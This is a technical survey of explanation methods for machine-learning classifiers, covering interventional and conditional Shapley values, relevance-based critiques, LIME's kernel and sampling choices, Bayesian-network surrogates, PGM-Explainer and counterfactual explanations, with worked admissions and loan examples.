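The interventional and conditional averages agree when the features are independent. Rozenfeld gives an example where they differ, using a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. If the age is 12 and the licence value is missing, the interventional average includes 12-year-olds with licences, while the conditional average uses only licence values that occur among 12-year-olds.

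The difference is clearest when one feature copies another. Janzing and colleagues use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ is a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1 and x₂ always equals x₁. In the case being explained, both are 1.

| Features known | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of x₁** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
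| **Share of x₂** | 0 | 0.25 |

The disagreement comes entirely from the third row. Someone who learns that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is 1, so the conditional expectation rises to 1. Setting x₂ to 1 inside the program changes nothing, because the function doesn't use x₂.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a noisy copy with a common cause. If the two features agree 90% of the time, the unused feature still has a conditional share of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the used one, while its interventional share remains zero.

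### Explaining the model or the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers a program receives. A person's age may affect whether they hold a licence, but an operator can type in any combination of age and licence status, and the program will compute an output. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the real features are related. To find an input's effect, one should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the interventional average does. On this view, a non-zero share for x₂ is an error, since f does not depend on x₂.

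Lundberg and Lee defined v as a conditional expectation and approximated it with the interventional average, assuming for simplicity that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional average is itself the right quantity. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used SHAP software now uses the interventional version.

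Defenders of conditional values, among them Kjersti Aas and her colleagues, want the model evaluated on realistic cases. Another argument for conditional values is that they can trace indirect influence. Suppose a bank's classifier uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity, and the two are strongly correlated. If an auditor includes ethnicity in the analysis, its interventional share would be zero, but its conditional share could reveal that the postcode was acting as a stand-in for it.

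*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends choosing according to purpose, with interventional values for studying the model and conditional values for studying relationships in the data. Rozenfeld rejects this compromise and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed, arguing that it treats correlation as causation. That objection is strong if the explanation is meant to show how the program used each input. It is weaker against the auditor, who wants to know what can be learned about ethnicity from the score. The conditional value would mislead only if the auditor reported it as evidence that the program had used ethnicity as an input.

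### Adding a causal graph

Another option is to state how the features affect one another. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over feature orders that put causes before their effects. These values don't satisfy the symmetry axiom, because a cause can get more credit than an effect that carries the same information.

In the copying example, if x₁ causes x₂, x₁ must come first and gets the whole 0.5. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ gets the whole 0.5, even though the function does not depend on it. Averaging the two results gives 0.25 each, the same as the conditional values. Rozenfeld proves that this equality holds for any model of two features and concludes that the conditional approach implicitly assumes causal arrows in both directions.

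Causal Shapley values, from Tom Heskes and colleagues, redefine v as what the output would be if someone set the known features in the real world and let the consequences follow. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, so each feature gets 0.25 averaged over both orders. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, so x₂ gets 0.

A third method, Shapley Flow, assigns shares to the arrows of the graph instead of to the features. For the chain from x₂ to x₁ to the output, it assigns 0.5 to each arrow, which shows that x₂ affects the output only through x₁.

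All three methods depend on the arrows being right, and data may not show whether they are. If x₁ and x₂ are perfect copies, the data look the same whether x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁, or a third variable causes both, yet the first two graphs give opposite asymmetric shares. A bank that wanted to play down a sensitive feature could place it later in the graph. Frye's method accepts partial causal knowledge, so the user need not draw every arrow, but Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out the graph only hides the assumptions. The interventional approach ignores every causal link between features, and the conditional approach treats every correlation as a causal link.

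### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. The argument has three premises:

1. Both usual ways of handling missing features have serious faults.
2. The additivity axiom lacks a clear justification when the model itself is not additive.
3. People want explanations that make a useful contrast or help them act, and an average over all orders does not reliably do either.

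For the first premise, they show that adding a redundant feature changes conditional shares. Suppose a university admits only applicants with both work experience and good grades, and half the applicants have each, independently of the other. For an applicant with both, each feature gets a share of 0.375. If the university then adds a copy of the grade record to its database, the share for work experience rises to 0.417 and each grade record gets 0.167. The two grade records together get 0.333, less than the 0.375 the single record got, although the university's decisions are the same.

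Interventional values have the opposite problem, because computing them involves testing the model on combinations of feature values that were absent from its training data. If one feature is always the product of two others, replacing it separately creates cases that cannot occur, and the explanation then depends on the model's output for those cases. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives unbiased results on the artificial cases that SHAP uses. Rozenfeld regards such problems as practical ones that better data or better extrapolation can often reduce, but these remedies do little about a developer who creates the problem on purpose.

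The second premise concerns models such as f = x₁ × x₂, where the features are independent and average zero. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Raising x₁ by 1 would add only 0.1 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 would add 10, so the equal split would be a poor guide to which feature to change.

A model with one feature illustrates the third premise. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person at x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a share of +2. Raising x further in response to this positive share would lower the person's score, as would any other change to x, because 2 is the maximum. Even comparing the score with the average can be unhelpful, because nobody may have the average score.

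These examples show that a Shapley value does not measure importance in every sense. It can still be used to divide a stated difference among features, under a stated treatment of missing features. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets conditions for reading more into SHAP values. One interpretation requires a stable model, meaning that similar cases get similar outputs, and two others require an additive model. In one of its examples, people of nearly the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs, so one person's value is little evidence of how the model uses age.

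### Irrelevant features with non-zero shares

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a different attack, starting from sufficient reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the decision. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the decision, nor to change it.
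2. A measure of importance should therefore give irrelevant features zero and relevant features something other than zero.
3. For some models, Shapley values do the reverse.
4. Shapley values can therefore mislead people about which features matter.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, demonstrate the third step with two yes/no features, all four combinations being equally likely:

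| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a contribution of +0.25. Learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, or −0.25. These contributions cancel, so x₁ has a Shapley value of 0, while x₂ has a value of 0.25.

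*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from three upwards, there are yes/no classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues also give an example in which small changes in the input cannot cause sudden jumps in the output. Choosing between interventional and conditional values would not help in the table above, because its features are independent and so the two coincide.

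The calculations are sound, and the dispute is about the second step. Consider someone applying to the university again, with work experience and good grades but no exam pass. Work experience and grades guarantee admission, so the other two facts are irrelevant. If the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally likely and the output is the decision, the Shapley values are:

- work experience: +0.365
- expected grades: +0.365
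- not a first application: −0.052
- no exam pass: −0.052

The last two numbers are misleading by the critics' standard, because changing those facts alone could not have led the classifier to reject this person. But the small negative share reflects that applying again does count against people on average, since the classifier admits two of the eight kinds of repeat applicant and four of the eight kinds of first-time applicant.

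Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They answer that irrelevant features should have no importance, because changing them is never needed to reverse a decision. This justifies the second step for someone who wants to know what fixes or changes the decision, but it does not show that comparing a case with the average is a mistake. Still, the zero for x₁ in the table is hard to defend to an ordinary user, who would probably take it to mean that x₁ did nothing.

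### Corrected scores

The critics have not abandoned Shapley's formula. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) puts the blame on averaging over sets of features that have no place in an explanation. The proposed repair, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) and later papers develop, changes what the formula divides:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise

A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature table, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The repeat applicant's work experience and grades get ½ each. The applicant with all four features had the sufficient reasons WG, WFE and FEG. For that applicant, work experience and grades get ⅓ each, and the first application and the exam get ⅙ each.

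Corrected scores also work for classes without a numerical order, such as "cat" and "dog", where an average output makes no sense. But they are never negative, so they do not distinguish facts for a decision from facts against it, and they do not reflect how close the classifier's score was to the threshold. They also require a reason to hold for every possible case, including applicants whose two grade records disagree.

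Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 datasets. They measured how far the two programs agreed on the five highest-ranked features, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average agreement ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on iris, a small dataset of flowers. Their claim that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two is too strong, given the result on iris. The comparison shows that the scores differ, but counting every difference as an error by SHAP requires accepting the second step of the argument.

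For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of cases to check whether features guarantee the decision, so the guarantee could fail for cases outside the sample.

### The cost of computing the shares

Calculating Shapley values exactly from the formula requires v(S) for every set of features, which means 16 sets for four features and more than a million for twenty. Each v(S) is an average over the missing features. Conditional values also require estimating a separate conditional distribution from data for each set.

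TreeSHAP, a method by Lundberg and colleagues for decision trees, works through the branches of a tree instead of listing the sets, and can add up the results over an ensemble of trees. Its original version estimates conditional averages from the proportions of training cases that reach each leaf. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a tree holds no information about variables it does not use. In the copying example, this version would therefore give x₂ a share of zero for a tree that tests only x₁, although true conditional values give it 0.25. A later version computes interventional averages over a chosen set of comparison cases.

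Exact Shapley values can also be computed efficiently for a class of logical circuits that includes yes/no decision trees and compiled diagrams like the one for the admissions classifier, if the features are independent. Building the circuit may still take a lot of computation.

Without such structure, exact computation is hard even for simple models. Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is intractable for logistic regression with independent features when the output is the probability. When the features depend on one another, it is intractable even for trivial classifiers on data that follow a naive Bayes model. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that corrected scores, which respect relevance, are unlikely to have a fast exact method even for the circuits above. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) identifies some families of classifiers for which corrected scores are tractable,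 but nuSHAP relies on sampling.

Most programs therefore approximate Shapley values by sampling sets of features and filling in the missing ones from a limited set of comparison cases, so two runs on the same prediction can give different shares. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) stresses that Shapley values are unique only for a given model, case and value function, and that sampling adds further variation. In Huang and Marques-Silva's experiments, SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the ranking by exact Shapley values. They computed the exact values as if every combination of feature values were equally likely, so some of the mismatch may come from a different choice of comparison cases.

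KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for approximating the Shapley values of any model, switches sets of features on and off, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted linear regression to them. If the regression includes every set and uses the right weights, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

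## Simple models fitted around one decision

LIME, which slightly predates KernelSHAP, also fits a weighted linear regression to a model's outputs, but with different weights. The regression is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier near one case, and its coefficients are the explanation.

### How LIME works

The name is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

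1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words. For an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create altered cases by switching off random parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out superpixels.
3. Run the classifier on every altered case and record the probability it gives.
4. Give each altered case a weight, which is larger the closer the case is to the original.
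5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K parts.

In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, π) = the sum, over the altered cases z, of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the classifier's output, x the original case, D a measure of distance and σ the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a complexity penalty, which LIME sets to zero for up to K parts and to infinity for more. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

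The classifier supplies only the values f(z). The person running LIME chooses the parts, how to alter them, the distance measure, the kernel width, the number of altered cases and K, or accepts the software's defaults.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back for testing. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, where this word didn't help, accuracy fell to 57.3%.

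"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, 25 did. There was no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway.

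### What a good fit proves

To test whether LIME finds the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can identify which features a simple classifier uses, but it doesn't show that LIME's surrogate model combines them as the classifier does.

The admissions classifier is small enough to fit a surrogate to all 16 kinds of applicant, with equal weights and no sampling. With "admit" coded as 1 and "reject" as 0, least squares gives

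score = −0.375 + 0.5W + 0.25F + 0.25E + 0.5G

With a cut-off of 0.5, this rule reproduces every decision. An applicant with only work experience and grades scores 0.625 and is admitted, while one with only work experience and a first application scores 0.375 and is rejected.

The rule treats the exam and the first application as equally important, although they are worth 1.33 and 2.23 in log-odds. The surrogate does not capture this difference because the difference never affects a decision at a threshold of 0.50.

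Suppose the university raises the threshold to 0.70. The applicants with probabilities of 0.6105 and 0.5642 no longer get in, but the surrogate still admits both. Refitting it to the new decisions gives −0.25 + 0.5W + 0.5G. The refitted surrogate no longer includes the exam or the first application, although both still affect the probability as before.

A surrogate fitted to the log-odds would avoid the problem. It would be −8.68 + 5.38W + 2.23F + 1.33E + 5.57G, which is the classifier itself, so it would be right at any threshold. This works only because the classifier's log-odds are a plain sum.

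Matching a classifier's decisions therefore does not show how the classifier makes them. A rule that matches every decision can still be useful, and a university that had one might prefer to use it instead of the classifier.

Researchers often measure fit by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Here R² is only 0.67, even though the surrogate gets all 16 decisions right, because it gives scores such as 0.625 where the decision is 1.

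Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models have no good explanation of this kind. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can express that. A linear surrogate may also be unfaithful when the classifier behaves irregularly even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered cases and showing it to the user. (They later proposed anchors, which do without a linear model.)

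### How near is near?

The width σ determines how much weight altered cases get when they differ from the original in several ways. The table shows how σ affects the explanation for the rejected applicant, who has work experience and is applying for the first time. The surrogates approximate the probability of admission and are fitted to all 16 kinds of applicant, so the results don't depend on random sampling. The squared distance is the number of answers that differ.

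| Coefficient of a "yes" | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| First application | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Exam pass | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Expected grades | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The exam has the second-largest coefficient in the narrowest neighbourhood and the smallest in the other two. With a width of 0.5, an explanation limited to two features would list grades and the exam, which determined this rejection. With a width of 1.5, it would list grades and work experience.

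With σ = 0.5, an applicant who differs in one answer has a weight of 0.018, and one who differs in two has almost none. The surrogate therefore describes what happens when this applicant changes a single answer. At σ = 1.5, it also reflects many applicants quite unlike this one.

According to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), LIME's default width is (3/4)√n for n features, which is 1.5 here. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that a suitable width is hard to find, particularly with many features, and that LIME's usual sampling ignores how features depend on one another. If a university kept two copies of each grade record, LIME's samples would include applicants whose copies disagree.

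### Random samples and the choice of parts

LIME normally uses a random sample of altered cases, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) separates this noise from real changes in the explanation. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced ages with the midpoints of age bands and left the forest unchanged. For comparison, Patel reran LIME and KernelSHAP on the original ages with new random samples.

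KernelSHAP's share for age changed by more than the noise in all six ways of forming the bands, while LIME's coefficient did so in only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, but the comparison was uneven because each KernelSHAP explanation averaged over 40 comparison cases for 1,500 sets of features, while LIME had 5,000 altered cases. The order of the features hardly changed in either method. LIME's R² stayed almost constant even where its coefficients moved, so it did not reflect the change.

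Patel had to turn off LIME's default sorting of the values of numerical features into quartiles of the training data. With it on, someone who enters an exact age gets an explanation about an age range.

For images, the user also has to decide how to divide the picture into regions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this for a network that classifies scanned documents. It measured agreement between runs by rank correlation, where 1 means the regions come in the same order every time.

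| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Quickshift and SLIC are programs designed for ordinary photographs. SLIC gave more stable explanations than Quickshift, but its surrogates fitted worse. The text boxes and the coarse grid did better partly because they have fewer regions to estimate. When Telnoff and colleagues combined text boxes with a fine 30-by-10 grid, agreement fell to 0.62.

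The choice of regions can also hide what the classifier uses. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier research found that covering the codes makes classifiers much less accurate. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box results, so the comparison could not reveal codes that only SLIC had found.

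### Weighing the evidence from repeated runs

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, turn the variation between runs into a score. They run LIME or SHAP many times on one case and reduce each result to a set of important features. They then apply Good's weight of evidence to the hypothesis that a particular reference set is the right one:

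weight = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of runs that produce exactly the reference set, and q = 1/2ᵏ is the starting probability of a set of k features. If 40 out of 50 runs produce the same two features, then p = 0.8, q = 0.25 and the weight is 2.48. The weight is infinite if every run produces the set and minus infinity if none does.

The meaning of the score depends on where the reference set comes from. For passengers on the Titanic, Conti and colleagues used sex and ticket class, which historians consider the main influences on survival. They explained a random forest's predictions for 50 passengers. Every LIME run produced this pair for 27 of them, and the other 23 had finite positive weights. SHAP always produced the pair for 23 passengers and never for the other 27. The forest may have relied on something else for those 27, such as age, so this result doesn't show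 that SHAP was wrong about them.

In an artificial dataset, three of ten features determined the class, and the other seven were noisy mixtures of those three. When the noise was low, LIME agreed better with the forest's ranking of features than with the three true features, because the forest was also using the mixtures. At one intermediate level of noise, LIME seemed to match the three true features better than it matched the forest's ranking. Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood reduced this discrepancy, which suggests that the default width was too large.

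Four other datasets had no outside reference, so Conti and colleagues averaged the attributions over all runs and used the smallest set of features that made up 80% of the total. The table shows how many of 50 cases had this set in every run or in none.

| Dataset | LIME: every run | LIME: no run | SHAP: every run | SHAP: no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
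| Mobile phones | 0 | 5 | 41 | 0 |
| Customer churn | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

SHAP was clearly more repeatable than LIME. Conti and colleagues tested LIME on the diabetes data with 100 to 5,000 altered cases, and it became steadier as the number increased.

Most of the finite weights were positive, and Conti and colleagues conclude that both methods give internally consistent explanations. This conclusion is too generous, because the formula gives a set of five features such a low starting probability that the set gets a weight of 1.24 even if only 5 of 50 runs produce it. The formula also compares two different things, since the starting probability is the chance that these features are important regardless of which others are, while p counts only runs that match the set exactly. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may be too strict and that other starting probabilities are possible.

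They also prove that the weight grows without limit as the variation between runs disappears. The proof assumes that the attributions vary independently and always add up to 1, which is possible only if they do not vary at all. The result is still plausible, since a method that hardly varies will keep producing the same set, and their simulations agree. But a method can give the same wrong answer every time. Sarpong and Commey also warn that people can deliberately make post hoc explanations misleading.

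### A Bayesian network as the surrogate

A linear surrogate gives each feature one coefficient, so it cannot show that a feature matters only in combination with others. For example, passing the exam decides the outcome for a first-time applicant who has only work experience or only grades, but makes no difference for an applicant who has both. A Bayesian network can represent this because its table for the class can have a separate row for each combination of values of the features that point to the class.

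Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020) propose such a surrogate for tabular data, called LINDA-BN, in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*. LINDA-BN scales the features from 0 to 1 and creates 300 altered cases by moving each feature a random distance of up to 0.1 either way. It runs the classifier on these cases, then sorts each feature's altered values into quarters and searches for a network that fits the results.

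The search is a hill climb, which makes small changes to the arrows as long as they improve the BIC score. BIC rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. If the network has more than ten variables, LINDA-BN shows only the Markov blanket of the class: its parents, its children and the children's other parents. Once these are known, the remaining variables add no information about the class.

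Moreira and colleagues use the network to judge how far to trust a prediction. They report high confidence if the features point to the class and one class has a probability close to 1. They report a contrast effect if the network favours the opposite class to the one the classifier predicted, and uncertainty if it favours the same class only weakly. If the class has no connection to any feature, they call the prediction unreliable.

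They tested these rules on neural networks for diabetes and breast cancer. The table shows the results on the diabetes test set, where no prediction fell into the unreliable group.

| Verdict | Correct, diabetes | Correct, no diabetes | False alarm | Missed diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 76% | 96% | 57% | 86% |
| Contrast effect | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 4% | 29% | 14% |

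Moreira and colleagues conclude that contrast effects and uncertainty mostly coincide with errors. In this table, however, most errors of both kinds received the high-confidence verdict, and contrast effects were more common among correctly identified patients than among false alarms. The error percentages are all multiples of a seventh, so each column may represent as few as seven patients. The verdicts also depend on the size of the changes: 92% of the diabetes cases were high confidence with very small changes, but almost 80% were uncertain with changes of up to half of a feature's range.

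An arrow between a feature and the class describes how the model responded to the altered cases. An arrow between two features cannot describe a relation in the original data, such as that between age and blood pressure in real patients, because the sampling changes each feature separately and removes such relations. The arrow can arise by chance in the sample, or from explaining away if the model combines the two features.

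The direction of an arrow is even less informative, because a network of two variables fits the data equally well with the arrow pointing either way, and the classifier always computes the class from the features. Moreira and colleagues caution against reading an arrow from the class to a feature as cause and effect.

### PGM-Explainer and graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies items partly by the items linked to them, for instance a trader's account by the accounts that rated it. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) explains such predictions with a Bayesian network whose variables are the items, called nodes. It picks nodes at random and replaces their features with the average over all nodes. When the task is to classify nodes, it records which nodes it altered and which nodes' predictions changed significantly. It repeats this 400 to 4,000 times, depending on the dataset.

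A large graph has too many nodes for a full search, so PGM-Explainer first tests pairs of nodes for dependence and discards the nodes that seem irrelevant to the prediction. It then learns a Bayesian network from the remaining nodes by hill climbing with the BIC score. The user can require that no arrows leave the prediction. In that case, the program learns the network without the prediction and adds the prediction at the end.

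In one example, the task is to identify a node's role in a small pattern of five nodes. The surrogate gives the predicted role a probability of 47.2% when nothing is known about the surrounding nodes. Information about one particular neighbour raises it to 65.8%.

Vu and Thai tested PGM-Explainer on six artificial datasets, counting the other nodes in the pattern as the correct explanation. They designed one dataset so that no single neighbour would reveal a node's role. On that dataset, PGM-Explainer found 95.3% of the correct nodes, compared with 74.1% for a version of SHAP and 61.2% for GNNExplainer, an earlier method for these networks. On two other datasets, it beat GNNExplainer's published results by less than one percentage point. They observed that the classifiers could sometimes identify a role without using the whole pattern, so they did not always need all the "correct" nodes.

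One test of PGM-Explainer used a network of Bitcoin traders. An account in an explanation failed the test if it had not rated the explained account or had rated it negatively. In PGM-Explainer's three-account explanations, 87.3% of the accounts passed, compared with 53.7% for SHAP. But these classifiers have three layers, so they can use information from accounts up to three links away, and the test would count an account two or three links away as a mistake even if the classifier had used it. In another test, ten people scored explanations for 48 handwritten digits and preferred PGM-Explainer's. Both tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

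The arrows again describe the model's behaviour on altered inputs. Vu and Thai prove that the surrogate keeps all the information about the prediction if there are enough samples and some Bayesian network can represent the sampled data exactly. The sampled data come from replacing features with averages, so the guarantee does not extend to relations between real traders.

When PGM-Explainer explains the label of a single node, an arrow between two other nodes can show that altering one changed the model's prediction for the other. When it explains the label of a whole graph, it records only whether it altered each node, and it chooses which nodes to alter independently, so arrows between nodes have the same limited meaning as arrows between features in LINDA-BN. If the user required all arrows connected to the prediction to point toward it, their direction comes from that setting.

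## Counterfactual explanations and the reasons owed to a person

A surrogate model describes how a classifier responds to many altered versions of a case. A counterfactual explanation describes one version that the classifier would have accepted, which may be all a refused applicant wants to know. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

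In its general form, a counterfactual explanation gives the feature values that led the classifier to return a score p, and other values that would have led it to return p′ if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues name three uses for such an explanation: understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better result next time. None of these requires the lender to reveal how the model works internally.

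A counterfactual explanation describes how the classifier behaves, which may not reflect how the world works. Wachter and colleagues mention a person who trusts Capricorns more than other people. This person would trust a particular Capricorn less if he had another star sign, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

### Searching for the closest accepted case

Almost any decision has a great many counterfactuals, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the original case. They solve

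min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, x′ the changed one, f the classifier's score, y′ the desired score and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises a changed case that misses the desired score, and the second penalises moving far from the original. A program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. Training a neural network uses the same kind of search, except that training adjusts the model's weights and keeps the data fixed.

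For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features k, of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies widely in the population. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

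This distance is undefined for most yes/no features. If 70% of applicants have work experience, the median answer is "yes" and most applicants match it, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. For the admissions classifier, it is simpler to count the changed answers and require the opposite decision.

### Two ways to reverse the rejection

The rejected applicant lacks two of the four features, the exam pass and the expected grades.

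| Changed answers | Probability of admission | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2552 | reject |
| Exam pass | 0.5642 | admit |
| Expected grades | 0.9890 | admit |
| Both | 0.9971 | admit |

Passing the exam or having the grades would each have been enough, so the applicant has two closest counterfactuals. (Each of the two missing qualifications is therefore a necessary reason for the rejection.)

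The failed exam had the smallest weight of evidence of the four facts, at −0.35, so an applicant who saw only the weights might have thought it unimportant. That weight compares failing the exam with knowing nothing about it, whereas a counterfactual compares failing with passing. Passing would have changed the exam's term from −0.35 to +0.98, a gain of 1.33, which is more than the 1.07 the applicant needed to reach the threshold.

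Whether a change reverses the decision depends on how much it adds to the log-odds and how far the applicant is below the admission threshold. For someone with work experience and none of the other three features, passing the exam adds the same 1.33 to the log-odds but raises the probability of admission only from 0.0354 to 0.1218, so the university would still reject them.

### Which case is closest?

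All six admitted profiles in the classifier's table are counterfactuals for the rejected applicant. In one of them, the applicant gains the exam pass and the grades but loses the work experience. Choosing the profile closest to the applicant's own excludes such odd cases, but leaves a tie between gaining the exam pass and gaining the grades. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals in many situations, because the smallest change may not be the most useful. Their search can find several because it starts from multiple random points and may reach a different solution each time.

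The choice of distance can also change the answer completely. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. They asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average result. The table shows four of their five students.

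| Student | Actual grade average and LSAT score | Counterfactual, unweighted squared distance | Counterfactual, MAD-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, white | 3.1 and 39.0 | 1.5 and 38.4 | 3.1 and 34.0 |
| B, white | 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| C, black | 3.3 and 28.0 | 5.3 and 28.9, and white | 3.3 and 33.5, and white |
| D, white | 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.7 and 34.9 |

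The unweighted distance counts a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, although LSAT scores vary far more. The search therefore tends to change the grade average and produces impossible values, such as −1.6. With the weighted distance, the search changes the LSAT score and keeps the grade average the same.

### Impossible and implausible cases

In the first version of this experiment, the search also gave students fractional and negative values for race, which is coded as 0 or 1 in the data. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they kept every feature within its range in the training data. Such limits apply to one feature at a time, so they would still allow impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work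 experience.

One reply is to change the classifier itself. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that is meant to make the model's counterfactuals plausible and consistent with limits on what people can change. A lender that adopted this method would have to accept a different model, and possibly different decisions, to get better explanations.

A counterfactual can be useful even when the change it describes is impossible. Student C's counterfactual requires a change of race, which is useless as advice but gives the student strong grounds for contesting the prediction. The counterfactuals for the white students leave race unchanged, although the same network produced their scores. A person therefore cannot infer from the absence of race in their own explanation that the classifier ignores race.

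### When the university retrains its classifier

Suppose the university updates the classifier with a new year's data, and the prior probability of admission falls from 0.30 to 0.24. With an exam pass, the rejected applicant would now have a probability of 0.488 and would not get in. With the grades, the probability would still be 0.985. Counterfactuals that barely cross the threshold are the most likely to fail after retraining, and a search for the smallest change tends to find them.

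*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods for finding counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes. Some replace each model parameter with a range and look for a counterfactual that works for every value in the ranges. Others calculate the probability that the counterfactual will hold after random retraining, or offer a set of actions that should remain valid across plausible future models.

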